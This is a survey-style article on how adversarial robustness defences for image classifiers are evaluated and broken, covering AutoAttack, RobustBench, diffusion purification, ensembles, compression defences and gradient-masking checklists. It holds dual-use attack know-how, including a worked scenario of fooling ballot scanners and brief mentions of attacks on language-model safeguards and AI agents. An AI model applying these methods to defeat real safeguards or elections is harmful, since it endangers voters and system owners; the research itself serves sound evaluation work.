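Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. Accuracy under attack was lower than the published figure for 48 of them, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 points for 8. For the remaining model, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the published figure, which had been obtained with 180 restarts of a 200-step attack.

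The comparison is inexact because some of the original evaluations used only part of the test set, and Croce and Hein had to retrain a few models from published code. Neither problem could plausibly explain drops of 30 points.

The re-test also changed the order of the models. The table shows five of the 25 that Croce and Hein tested on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Model | Reported accuracy | AutoAttack |
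|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Xu | 68.7% | 36.45% |
| Wang and Zhang, second model | 66.9% | 26.93% |
| Carmon and colleagues | 62.5% | 59.53% |
| Madry and colleagues | 47.04% | 44.04% |
| Pang and colleagues, without adversarial training | 31.4% | 0.00% |

The two models with the highest reported accuracy dropped to 17th and 22nd place, below the adversarially trained model from 2018 that they had appeared to beat by about 20 points. The new leader used adversarial training with additional data.

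The targeted DLR attack was the most dependable of the four. It was never more than 12 points worse than the best attack on the same model, whereas the largest gaps were 89 points for cross-entropy, 70 for Square Attack and 59 for FAB. Square Attack reduced accuracy below the published figure on only 17 models, but these included all nine on MNIST. Most adversarially trained networks lost little accuracy; the TRADES model, for example, lost about three points.

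### RobustBench

*RobustBench* (2020) used AutoAttack to build a public leaderboard, which *VanillaBench* (2026) calls the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness. Entrants submit trained models, and the leaderboard tests them all with the same attacks at the same budget.

RobustBench accepts only classifiers that give the same output each time they receive the same image, have gradients that are generally non-zero, and run no optimisation loop on each input. These rules exclude defences such as random resizing, thermometer encoding and Defense-GAN. AutoAttack's standard settings are a poor test of such defences, so their exclusion does not necessarily mean they are weak. AutoAttack can also flag a result as possibly too high. The organisers invite other researchers to submit adaptive attacks, especially against flagged models.

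Scores on CIFAR-10 have risen since the first re-test, in which the best model kept 59.53% accuracy at a budget of 8/255. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) cite 70.69% against white-box attacks for one of the most recent leading defences in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, but do not state the budget. ImageNet is harder, and in the 2020 re-test an adversarially trained network with a clean accuracy of 63.4% kept 27.6% at 4/255, half the CIFAR-10 budget.

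*VanillaBench* points out that the RobustBench leaderboard lists only robust models, so readers cannot see how much lower each model's clean accuracy is than an ordinary network's. It found that the newest robust models come closer to ordinary ones in clean accuracy than the early models did. The gap is still substantial, especially on CIFAR-100.

A high rank under one norm is also weak evidence that a model will resist other attacks. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists this among the main limits of adversarial training, along with poor scaling to large models. Talluri cites a benchmark by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 models with nine attacks at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the worst attack for each model, accuracy fell below random guessing.

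### Zero gradients in ballot scanners

Mahmood and colleagues found a case that AutoAttack's designers had not covered. Most American voters fill in bubbles on paper ballots, and a scanner decides whether each bubble is marked. The researchers asked what could happen if manufacturers used neural networks in the scanners. A dishonest printing company might add a faint pattern to an empty bubble, so that the scanner counts it as a vote even though it looks blank to the voter.

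They trained six common types of classifier on images of bubbles, without any defence, and did not test any manufacturer's real system. They then ran PGD against a ResNet-20 trained on clearly filled and clearly empty bubbles, using 500 images of each. The gradient was exactly zero at the first step on all 1,000 images.

For one marked image, a ResNet-20 gave logits of 49.218 for "mark" and −48.582 for "blank". The computed probabilities were exactly 1 and 0, so the gradient of the cross-entropy loss was zero. For a similar image, the logits were 18.516 and −18.059, and the gradient was nonzero.

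Mahmood and colleagues believe they are the first to report this in models without a defence. Graphics cards make it worse by using a faster number format with fewer digits, but the problem also occurs in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. A random start does not reliably help, because the gradient can be zero at the new point too.

The DLR loss, the obvious remedy, cannot be computed for a model with two classes because its denominator contains the third-largest logit. Replacing that logit with the second-largest would not work. The numerator and denominator would then be the same size, so the loss would be −1 for every correct answer and +1 for every wrong one. Because it would stay at −1 until the label flipped, it would give an attacker no direction to follow.

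Mahmood and colleagues therefore kept only the numerator:

loss = −(z_correct − z_other)

For the first image, this loss is −97.8. Lowering the logit for "mark" or raising the one for "blank" by 1 raises the loss by 1, however large the logits are. Scaling the logits now changes the loss, but that doesn't hinder an attack that uses only the sign of the gradient unless the numbers become extreme.

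They ran Auto-PGD on the same type of network with both losses:

| Budget | Cross-entropy | Numerator of the DLR |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 100% | 100% |
| 16/255 | 100% | 99.5% |
| 32/255 | 100% | 92.1% |
| 64/255 | 100% | 50.0% |
| 255/255 | 100% | 0% |

With a budget of 255/255, an attacker can replace any image with any other, so the true accuracy in the last row must be 0%, but the cross-entropy attack gave 100%. At small budgets the two columns hardly differ, so a test at 8/255 alone would have shown nothing unusual. A network trained on the harder data, which included ambiguous marks, showed almost the opposite pattern. At 4/255, its accuracy was 16.8% under the cross-entropy attack and 0% under the attack with the modified loss.

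The study used Auto-PGD rather than the full AutoAttack set, so it does not show that the full set would have missed the problem. Square Attack, for instance, might have found it. But the targeted DLR loss needs four logits, so the standard set cannot be run on a two-class model without modification.

The study also shows that a good leaderboard score may not be enough to protect an election. Suppose a candidate trails by 39.5% to 41.5% and 12% of voters leave the contest blank. If every ballot carries the pattern and it works on one bubble in ten, the scanner's robust accuracy on blank bubbles is 90%, but the trailing candidate gains 1.2 points from the blank ballots. A tenth of the leader's ballots also appear to have a second vote. If 30% of those voters submit the ballot anyway, the leader drops to about 40.3% and the other candidate wins with 40.7%.

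### Fixed tests and hand-made attacks

Croce and Hein presented AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack. Tramèr and colleagues argued that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", since no single method would have broken all thirteen defences. The two studies appeared within weeks of each other and tested four of the same defences, which allows a rough comparison, although the networks or budgets differ in some rows.

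| Defence | Hand-made attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| k-WTA | 0.16% (ResNet-18) | 18.50% (DenseNet121) |
| Pang and colleagues' new training loss | Under 0.5% | 0.00% |
| Pang and colleagues' group of networks | 0% (ε = 0.01) | 0.00% (ε = 0.02) |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 32% | 26.3% |

ME-Net drops random pixels and reconstructs the image, so Croce and Hein adjusted their attacks for randomised models before testing it. Apart from that adjustment, their fixed set of attacks needed no knowledge of the defences, and it did about as well as the specialists' attacks in three of the four rows.

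AutoAttack showed that the 52.4% robust accuracy claimed for the k-WTA network was false, but its own figure was still too high. Three of its attacks rely on gradients, which the k-WTA layer is designed to disrupt. FAB found no adversarial examples, while the two Auto-PGD attacks cut accuracy from 79.28% on clean images to 39.99% with cross-entropy and 32.34% with the targeted DLR loss. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, was the most effective and left 20.44%. When Croce and Hein gave it twice as many queries and ten restarts, it left 8.0% on a sample of 500 images. Li and colleagues also relied on Square Attack to expose their unstable TRADES network, because each of AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks still left accuracy at about 19%.

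A fixed test makes results comparable. If two teams write their own attacks and report robust accuracies of 40% and 50%, the second model may be more robust, or the second team may be worse at attacking. With AutoAttack, anyone can repeat the measurement, and a defence's inventor cannot weaken the attack by choosing poor settings. This is a strong reason to require AutoAttack, given how many of the 49 published figures were too high.

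But people who design defences know the test in advance. Someone who tries twenty designs and publishes the one with the best AutoAttack score may have selected a design that its four attacks are bad at breaking, even without meaning to. Later attacks have found more errors. Talluri cites one by Guo and colleagues that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences, although he does not give the margins. An attacker who studies the defence can also try attacks outside the standard set.

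It makes sense to run the fixed test first, because it takes little effort and catches most failures, and then to attack the particular weak points of any model that passes. The fixed test alone is enough for a leaderboard to rank similar models, but a claim that a particular model is robust needs both steps, and the targeted attack matters more when the design is unusual. Adaptive testing has also reduced the robustness claimed for language-model safeguards. Talluri cites an attack that raised the success rate against one defended model from 2% to 50%.

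Hand-made attacks take expert time, so researchers have tried to give the work to AI agents. In *AutoAdvExBench* (March 2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues found that their agent broke 75% of defences written as homework-style exercises but only 13% of those with real research code. A stronger language model broke 54% and 21%, respectively.

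## Randomised defences that passed standard tests

The RobustBench leaderboard excludes defences that draw fresh random noise on every run. Researchers proposing such defences have still tested them with AutoAttack and compared the results with the leaderboard. In 2022 and again in 2024, a partly random defence appeared to beat the best adversarially trained models in these comparisons. Later attacks removed much of the apparent robustness in the first case and nearly all of it in the second.

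### Cleaning an image with a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. During training, it sees pictures with different amounts of noise added and learns to predict the noise. If it then starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, it ends with a new, realistic picture. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used such a model to purify images before classification, much as PixelDefend had done with an older kind of generative model. Their defence, DiffPure, works as follows:

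1. Take the input image x, which an attacker may have altered, and mix it with random Gaussian noise n: x* = √α · x + √(1 − α) · n.
2. Run the diffusion model from that noise level back to zero. Each step removes some noise and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise.
3. Give the resulting image to an ordinary classifier.

Neither network needs adversarial training, so the same purifier can protect any existing classifier. The main setting is the amount of noise, which must be enough to remove the attacker's changes without destroying the picture's content. For CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues went a tenth of the way to pure noise. Removing that much noise takes 100 denoising steps.

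They proved that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together, and concluded that the noise washes out the attack. The theorem does not establish how close the two distributions get. With the usual noise schedule, α is about 0.9 at this point. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32, five times the largest change that a budget of 8/255 allows to any one colour value. But an attacker can change all 3,072 colour values at once, and such a change has an L2 length of about 3.3 after step 1. The noise in the direction of the attack still has a standard deviation of 0.32, so the change is about ten standard deviations long. Anyone who knew the attacker's pattern could easily detect it in the noisy image.

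A second theorem gives an upper bound on the distance between the purified image and the clean original. The bound is smallest when the defence adds no noise, and it then equals the length of the attacker's change. The theorem therefore can't show that purification brings an attacked image closer to the original.

### What Nie and colleagues measured

Under AutoAttack with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, DiffPure kept 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 65.24% for the best adversarially trained network of the same size without extra training data. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255 and a ResNet-50, DiffPure kept 40.93% and the best adversarially trained network kept 37.89%. DiffPure also seemed to resist attacks it had not been prepared for. With a larger L2 budget, it kept 70.9% on CIFAR-10, while a network trained against L-infinity attacks kept 19.2%.

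Nie and colleagues made a serious effort to attack their own defence. They averaged gradients over 20 noise draws, ran both the standard version of AutoAttack and its version for random models, and reported the lower result. Each attack step was slow, so they used only 512 test images, but they tested the models they compared it with on the same images. They also ran Square Attack separately, which left 85.42% accuracy on CIFAR-10. This was well above the AutoAttack figure, and they took it as direct evidence that gradient masking was not a problem.

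In another experiment, Nie and colleagues removed the fresh noise from the denoising steps and kept only the noise in step 1. Robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%, while clean accuracy rose slightly. They suggested that randomness makes a model more robust, but the same result would appear if the randomness only made the attack's gradients worse.

### Getting a gradient through a hundred steps

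Computing a gradient through a chain of operations normally requires storing the intermediate results of every step, so memory use grows with the number of steps. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) could fit at most 20 denoising steps into 40 gigabytes. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes the failure of earlier automatic attacks on these defences to memory use, randomness, and gradients that vanish or explode over many steps.

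Attackers have tried four ways around the memory limit.

| Method | How it works | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | Treats the purifier as if it left the image unchanged | The purifier changes the image a great deal |
| Adjoint method | Reconstructs the intermediate images backwards from the result | Small reconstruction errors build up |
| Surrogate process | Removes the same total noise in fewer, larger steps | Gives the gradient of a slightly different defence |
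| Checkpointing | Stores the image at each step and recomputes the rest when needed | Takes longer, and must replay exactly the same noise |

BPDA defeated PixelDefend, which is designed to keep its output close to its input. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares several purifiers on clean images and finds that blurring and JPEG compression also keep the output close to the original, but diffusion purifiers do not. A gradient that ignores the purifier therefore works poorly for attacking diffusion purifiers.

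Nie and colleagues recognised that approximate gradients were a weakness of earlier tests and used the adjoint method instead. It is exact in theory, but a computer has to solve its equations in finite steps. If each of 100 steps shrinks a value by 10%, undoing a step exactly means dividing by 0.9, but a simple solver that runs the same rule backwards multiplies by 1.1. After 100 backward steps it recovers only 37% of the original value. DiffPure's steps are far smaller, but a denoising network can react sharply to small differences in its input, so the method may compute each part of the gradient at a slightly wrong image.

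Nie and colleagues checked for such errors in a one-variable example with a known answer, and the error shrank as the steps got smaller. They also reported that using steps a tenth as long barely changed DiffPure's robust accuracy. The first check involves no neural network, and the second is only mildly reassuring, since an attack with a consistently poor gradient would also give similar accuracy at both step sizes.

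### Lee and Kim's re-evaluation

Lee and Kim used the surrogate process. They computed gradients on a version of the defence with fewer denoising steps, often five, then tested the adversarial images on the full defence. They ran PGD for 200 iterations and averaged each gradient over 20 noise draws, which takes 20,000 passes through the diffusion network for each image even with five denoising steps. They repeated every experiment five times on 512 CIFAR-10 images.

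DiffPure's accuracy fell to 46.84%. Combining their results with the original one shows that both the gradient and the attack mattered.

| Gradient | AutoAttack | PGD with averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Adjoint method | 70.64% (Nie and colleagues) | 74.38% |
| Surrogate process | 63.60% | 46.84% |

PGD looked weaker than AutoAttack with adjoint gradients, but was stronger by nearly 17 percentage points with better gradients. On why AutoAttack did worse, Lee and Kim say only that it may not suit random defences. It was probably partly because Auto-PGD shortens its steps when the loss stops rising, and in a random model the loss also fluctuates by chance.

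Square Attack has a similar difficulty, because DiffPure's scores change between queries even when the image stays the same. DiffPure's accuracy under Square Attack was 85.42%, almost 39 points above its later accuracy under PGD, so the Square Attack result could not rule out masking.

The best adversarially trained network of the same size kept 66.01% accuracy under PGD, 19 points more than DiffPure. Lee and Kim attacked those networks for only 20 iterations, but more iterations would probably not have closed the gap. The claim about L2 attacks held up much better. With an L2 budget of 0.5, Nie and colleagues had reported 78.58% accuracy, and Lee and Kim measured 79.45%.

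Other purifiers lost more. GDMP, which also uses a diffusion model, fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06%. DISCO, which repairs images with a different kind of network, fell from 47.18% to 0%. Lee and Kim also tested SODEF, a defence that adds a stabilised layer to a classifier. With adjoint gradients, SODEF seemed to raise robust accuracy from 53.69% to 57.76%, but with exact gradients it was 49.28%, lower than for the classifier alone.

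The weak tests had also led designers to make bad choices. GDMP adds guidance, a term that pulls the purified image towards the input to preserve its content. Lee and Kim compared two kinds of guidance with no guidance.

| Guidance | Clean accuracy | Under BPDA | Under PGD with averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| Pixel-by-pixel similarity | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
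| Structural similarity | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

Using structural similarity removed most of the defence's robustness, presumably because it restores the attacker's changes along with the image's content. A designer who relied on BPDA would still have chosen it, because under that attack it seemed to add six points of clean accuracy with almost no loss of robustness.

Nie and colleagues had also reported that DiffPure and adversarial training work better together than separately, but Lee and Kim found the opposite. In their tests, a strong adversarially trained network kept 69.03% accuracy under attack by itself and 58.24% behind a purifier that added as much noise as DiffPure.

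### One run or many

The measured accuracy of a randomised defence depends on how the evaluator counts mistakes over repeated runs. Suppose an attacker has altered 100 images. The defence always labels 50 correctly, mislabels 40 in one run out of five, and mislabels the other 10 in four runs out of five.

| What counts as a failure of the defence | Expected robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| A mistake on a single run | 84% |
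| At least one mistake in ten runs | 54% |
| Mistakes in all ten runs | 99% |
| A wrong majority vote over 11 runs | 90% |

Athalye and colleagues had also scored defences by the ten-out-of-ten rule, which favours the defender. Later critics were more concerned about attackers who can resubmit. For example, someone trying to get a banned picture past an upload filter can send the same file ten times and succeeds if the filter misses it once.

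In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue that scoring a single run underestimates this risk, and propose evaluating each image several times. They also found that averaging gradients over all noise draws can weaken an attack. For example, raising a pixel might move the image closer to a wrong label under four of ten draws and further from one under the other six. If the gradients are +1 for the four and −0.7 for the six, the average is −0.02, and the attack lowers the pixel. An attacker who ignored the six and raised the pixel might fool the defence on 40% of runs, and would then succeed at least once in five submissions 92% of the time. Their attack therefore concentrates on the vulnerable purifications.

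Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, attribute diffusion purification's reputation for robustness to inaccurate gradients and poor test procedures. They also dispute the explanation that it works by returning any image to the range of natural ones, where the classifier is reliable. According to their theoretical analysis, a gradient-based attack mainly acts on the diffusion model and steers it towards outputs that the classifier gets wrong, so the attacker's pattern does not have to survive purification.

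The conference version of *DiffBreak* reports that robustness collapses once the evaluation accounts for randomness and resubmission. Kassis and colleagues also tried a majority vote over several purified copies, which restored some robustness. Another attack, which made smooth, broad changes to the image, also defeated the vote.

Repeated scoring can also be unfair to a defence. If the defence sometimes mislabels an unmodified photograph, an attacker can resubmit that photograph until a mistake occurs. Lee and Kim found that combining 40 runs raised clean accuracy by 8.17 points at a high noise level, so many of the single-run errors on clean images were due to chance. An evaluator who counts any mistake in ten runs should therefore report clean accuracy under the same rule, to separate errors caused by the attack from those the defence makes without one.

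The right rule depends on the threat model. A single run is enough when the attacker has only one chance, as with a camera that photographs a passing car once. A service that accepts unlimited uploads needs the stricter count.

### What remained, and how defenders replied

Under Lee and Kim's attack, DiffPure still classified nearly half of the altered CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with almost none for the undefended classifier. The attack used approximate gradients, so the real figure may be lower. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) investigated the source of the remaining robustness by letting the attacker know the random draws as well as the networks. It concludes that these defences mostly use randomness to evade the attack's best directions and do little to remove the perturbation. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*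 used a different method and reached a compatible result, that purification tends to weaken or redirect a perturbation and seldom restores the original response.

The protection still has some value, because an attacker usually can't know a server's future random numbers, and a defender may keep fresh random numbers secret under Kerckhoffs' principle. But the defence then depends more on how many attempts the attacker gets.

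Most defenders accepted that the early tests were too weak and proposed better purifiers. Lee and Kim purified each image eight times with gradually increasing noise and combined ten such runs. Under their attack, this defence kept 55.82% accuracy on CIFAR-10, nine points more than DiffPure but about ten fewer than the best adversarially trained network. On ImageNet it kept 42.15%, compared with 39.11% for the best adversarially trained model they tested, although they ran the attack for only 20 iterations. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* instead trains the diffusion model on adversarial perturbations so that it learns to remove them. *ADBM* (2024) also trains a purifier to remove these perturbations. It calls earlier adaptive tests of DiffPure insufficient and instead uses ordinary PGD with exact gradients from checkpointing and many noise draws.

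*TARO* (2026) responds to the attack that uses broad, smooth changes. It confirms that this attack reduces a standard diffusion purifier to 0.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and reports that its own method stays substantially more robust, including against adversarial images computed on the standard purifier. The 0.0% is not comparable with Lee and Kim's 46.84%, because the attack limits how different the image looks according to a perceptual measure and does not keep each pixel within 8/255 of its original value. The result therefore doesn't refute the original L-infinity claim, but it does count against the broader claim that purification protects against unseen kinds of attack.

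Exact gradients have since become more common. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests purifiers for AI agents that read web pages as images, and uses checkpointing to compute gradients through every denoising step. Re-scoring the finished attacks on 32 new sets of noise draws changed accuracy by at most 2.6 points, so the attacks' success did not depend much on particular draws. Running the attack for longer and adding a restart lowered one purifier's accuracy by 2.5 points and another's by 15. That check used only 20 pages, so the 15-point drop could plausibly be anything from 2.5 to 30 points, but it still suggests that the shorter attack had not converged against that purifier.

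### Ensemble everything everywhere

In August 2024 Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere". Partly inspired by the constant movement of the human eye, the defence makes copies of the image at several resolutions, adds noise and small random shifts to each, and gives the network all the copies together. It also trains a separate classifier on each of several layers inside the network and combines their predictions. Fort and Lakshminarayanan expected an attack that fools the last layer to have less effect on earlier layers.

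To combine the predictions, the defence first adjusts the scores so that no single layer or class can dominate. For each class, it then takes the median score across the layers, or the score at another fixed rank. An attacker who fully controls one or two layers therefore can't decide the result.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255, without adversarial training. Adding some adversarial training raised the figures to about 78% and 51%, above those of the best models on RobustBench.

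As further evidence, they reported that attacks aimed at a particular class produced patterns that people could recognise as that class, whereas a successful perturbation of an ordinary network usually looks like static. By following the gradient far enough, they could also use the classifier to generate pictures. Robust networks often behave this way, as some of the targeted attacks in the Adversarial Vision Challenge had shown. The recognisable gradients therefore seemed to show that the network had learned to process images more as people do. Such gradients also seemed hard to reconcile with masking, because a masked gradient should be useless.

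In November 2024 Jie Zhang and colleagues, including Carlini, Croce, Hein and Tramèr, re-evaluated the defence and found that its randomness and its method of combining predictions caused severe gradient masking. Using standard adaptive techniques, they reduced robust accuracy at 8/255 from 62% to 4% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 1% on CIFAR-100. Random guessing would score 10% and 1%. The original paper reported a higher starting figure of 72% on CIFAR-10, so the two papers may describe different versions of the model.

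Taking a median can hide useful gradients. Suppose five layers favour the correct class over a wrong one by 4, 3, 2, 1 and −1 points. The median is 2, and its gradient depends only on the third layer. Once the attack has lowered that layer's lead below 1, the median becomes 1 and the gradient switches to the fourth layer. Each step uses the gradient of only one layer, so it may undo earlier progress. An attacker can avoid this by following the gradient of the average of all five layers and checking the result on the real defence. BPDA uses the same idea.

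The re-evaluation also weakens the argument that recognisable gradients indicate robustness. A gradient may show how large changes gradually turn a cat into a dog, even though much smaller, less meaningful changes also fool the network. Some of the visible structure may come from the network's design, because a network that receives coarse copies of an image will respond to broad patterns. In either case, the pictures show only the directions that a particular attack found, so they cannot rule out other directions that would lower robust accuracy.

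### Compression and a gradient no better than noise

A fixed preprocessor can also mask gradients, without the randomness involved in these two defences. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) studied defences that compress and decompress an image before classification. Compression is meant to discard the attacker's changes along with other fine detail. The same four researchers had argued earlier in 2025 that this made classifiers more robust, and they re-examined that claim with stronger attacks on ImageNet.

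They tested JPEG and several neural networks trained to compress images. Each network gives the same output every time. Designers judge such networks by two measures:

- Distortion is the average difference between an image and its reconstruction.
- Realism is how closely the reconstructions as a group resemble natural images.

A reconstruction can be realistic without being accurate. If compression has discarded the exact texture of a tree, a realistic model fills in other plausible leaves, while a model trained only for low distortion tends to leave a blur. One of the tested models, CRDR, has a setting that lets researchers vary realism within the same network.

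The table gives accuracy with a ResNet-50 classifier at 4/255, with ten PGD steps. Hyperprior is a compression model trained only for low distortion.

| Attack | Hyperprior | CRDR, low realism | CRDR, high realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.73% | 46.02% | 61.72% |
| PGD on the classifier alone | 48.76% | 44.92% | 59.80% |
| PGD through compression and classifier | 78.84% | 16.30% | 35.88% |
| BPDA, treating compression as no change | 10.94% | 39.36% | 56.36% |
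| BPDA with a network trained to imitate the compression | 0.98% | 28.96% | 47.62% |

PGD had no effect on Hyperprior even with full access to its gradients, while an attack that ignored the compression did much better. To test whether the gradients contained useful information, Räber and colleagues replaced the part that passes through Hyperprior with random numbers. After 400 steps on 5,000 images, accuracy was 78.92% with the true gradient and 79.22% with the random one. At 16/255, the random version was slightly more effective, reducing accuracy to 76.58% compared with 77.84%. Hyperprior's gradient was therefore about as useful to the attacker as noise. Attacking with the imitation network's gradient instead reduced accuracy to less than 1%.

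With CRDR, by contrast, the true gradient gave the strongest attack in the table, so it gave PGD useful information. Räber and colleagues then increased the number of steps from 10 to 400, which reduced accuracy from 16.24% to 7.68% at low realism and from 36.10% to 19.22% at high realism. Accuracy changed little after the first 100 steps. High realism also gives better clean accuracy, which explains part of the difference between the two settings. But of the images that the model labelled correctly before the attack, 31% were still labelled correctly after it at high realism, compared with only 17% at low realism.

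Räber and colleagues checked whether realism was merely masking gradients more effectively. Using a method from Zhang and colleagues' re-evaluation, they plotted the loss around attacked images. The loss varied about six times as much with either version of CRDR as with the bare classifier, which suggests some masking in both. But the loss surface was no rougher with high realism than with low realism. At 16/255 the high-realism model kept only 1.30% accuracy after 400 steps, so the attack did not simply stall. They concluded that realism itself makes attacks harder, perhaps because the invented detail covers the attacker's pattern and keeps the image within the range of images the classifier was trained on.

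Their evidence supports a difference that masking does not obviously explain, but it is not conclusive. All the attacks in their main comparison follow gradients of some kind, so a search that uses only the model's outputs might still find more adversarial examples. At the largest budget, attacks using the imitation network sometimes beat those using the true gradient, which is a sign of masking. They also tested only a few realistic models and did not repeat the experiments with different random seeds.

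Räber and colleagues list CRDR at 35.88% on ImageNet, close to the 38.71% of DiffPure, a diffusion purifier, and CRDR takes far less computation to run. But CRDR's figure comes from a ten-step attack, and its accuracy fell to about 19% with more steps, so the comparison is less favourable to CRDR than it first appears. Lee and Kim's ImageNet figures for diffusion purifiers come from 20-step attacks and might fall in the same way. Räber and colleagues also criticised Lee and Kim for testing their improved purifier only with the attack that had broken the old one, without designing a new attack for it.

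Finally, they placed high-realism CRDR in front of 11 leading models from RobustBench, and it lowered the accuracy of every one. As Lee and Kim had found with diffusion purification, cleaning the image did not help a network that was already robust.

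## Tests for gradient masking and their errors

Athalye and colleagues published a list of five warning signs with their study of the ICLR defences. Each sign is a result that should not occur if the evaluator's attack works properly. One sign is based on comparing black-box and white-box attacks, the test that misled Nie and colleagues about DiffPure.

| Warning sign | What it shows when present | What its absence leaves open |
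|---|---|---|
| A single-step attack beats an iterative one | The iterative search gets stuck or uses bad settings | Both attacks may fail for the same reason, such as a gradient of zero |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box attack | The white-box attack missed adversarial examples | The black-box attack may be weak too |
| An attack with no limit on the change fails on some images | The attack is faulty, since it could swap the image for one from another class | The attack may succeed with large changes and still miss small ones |
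| Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradients do not | The gradient did not lead to examples that are fairly common | The examples may be too rare for sampling to find |
| A larger budget does not raise the success rate | The attack makes no use of the extra room | The success rate may rise with the budget and still be too low throughout |

A warning sign of gradient masking shows that an attack is failing, but the defence may not be the cause. For example, ten steps of 0.001 move a pixel value by at most 0.01, while a single step of 0.031 uses the full perturbation budget common for CIFAR-10. The single-step attack could easily do better even on a network with useful gradients, so an evaluator should correct the settings before attributing the failure to the model.

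The black-box comparison revealed gradient masking in thermometer encoding, but Verma and Swami took false reassurance from the budget check. Athalye and colleagues had warned that their five signs might not cover every case of masking.

### What a failed random search proves

For the random search, Athalye and colleagues suggest sampling 100,000 or more points within the budget. Suppose one point in a million is adversarial. The chance that every sample misses is

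(1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ e^(−0.1) ≈ 90.5%

The search therefore finds an adversarial example only about 9.5% of the time. Raising that to 95% would take about 3 million samples.

For images, the share of perturbations that change the label is often far smaller than one in a million. Consider a linear classifier with 3,072 input values, all of equal weight w, and an attacker who can raise or lower each value by ε. Choosing every direction correctly lowers the score by 3,072wε. Suppose half of that, 1,536wε, is enough to change the label. If the attacker picks each direction at random, the changes mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by only about 55wε. The chance that one random pattern changes the label is below 10⁻¹⁶⁶, yet a single gradient step finds a pattern that does. Random sampling therefore can't distinguish this vulnerable model from a robust one.

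### A defence that passed all five checks

Researchers nonetheless began to treat the list as a test that a defence could pass. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cites eight papers that used the list this way and presents a counterexample from one of them.

The counterexample is parametric noise injection, which adds fresh random noise to a network's weights or activations on each run:

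ṽᵢ = vᵢ + αᵢ · η

Here vᵢ is a weight or activation, η is Gaussian noise with about the same spread as the values in that layer, and αᵢ is a scale that the network learns during adversarial training. In the "layerwise" version, all the weights in a layer share one scale.

Popovic and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes and DeiT-S, a transformer, on all 1,000, each with and without the noise. They attacked all the networks using ten-step PGD with five restarts, then repeated the attack on the noisy networks with EOT, averaging each gradient over 25 noise draws for ResNet-50 and five for DeiT-S. The table gives the layerwise results.

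| Network and budget | No noise, PGD | Noise, PGD | Noise, PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 2/255 | 65.44% | 70.26% | 62.70% |
| ResNet-50, 4/255 | 50.94% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| DeiT-S, 2/255 | 42.33% | 44.84% | 40.60% |
| DeiT-S, 4/255 | 27.24% | 31.07% | 25.90% |

For the ResNet-50 at 4/255, an apparent gain of almost ten points became a loss of more than six. Across all versions of the method, the noisy network did worse than the plain one in all 16 comparisons under PGD with EOT. Under a single-step attack with EOT, the noise still seemed to help in seven of the 16, so the test needed an iterative search as well as averaged gradients.

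The noise made the gradients less accurate but not useless, and PGD still beat the single-step attack on every noisy network. An attack weakened this way can give the expected order in all five comparisons and still miss many adversarial examples, because the five signs are better for detecting an attack that has broken down than one that has only lost some strength.

Popovic and colleagues did not run the full checklist on their own networks. They relied on the passing results reported in the paper that introduced the method. The counterexample would be stronger if the same trained network had passed the checks and then failed under EOT. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding EOT to the list, but warn that the longer list would still miss some cases.

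### Failed black-box attacks as evidence

*Defense Through Diverse Directions* (Bender, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes comparing white-box and black-box attacks as the typical way to look for obfuscated gradients. Its black-box attacker uses a substitute network trained on the same data, so the check depends on how well attacks transfer from the substitute to the defended network. Two recent papers rely on similar comparisons.

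*Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (Chaudhary and Doppalpudi, 2025) proposes a defence for a neural network that detects malicious Windows programs. When the network is uncertain, the defence rounds the program's measured features more coarsely and consults a second classifier. Five white-box attacks succeeded on 31.2% to 37.2% of programs. One black-box attack, limited to 5,000 queries, succeeded on 24.3%, and another, limited to 3,000 queries, succeeded on 18.7%. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi concluded that the robustness was genuine.

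The paper's other results contradict this. Its adaptive attack, which uses BPDA and EOT and is described as the strongest, succeeded on 31.5% of programs, while Carlini and Wagner's standard attack succeeded on 37.2%. An attacker who knows the defence can always run the standard attack, so a good adaptive attack should do at least as well. Unequal budgets might explain the difference, since the paper does not give the budget for either attack. But it also attributes the defence's results against Carlini and Wagner's attack to "gradient disruption" from the rounding, which is close to a description of masking. The weak black-box results therefore do not show that the defence is free of gradient masking.

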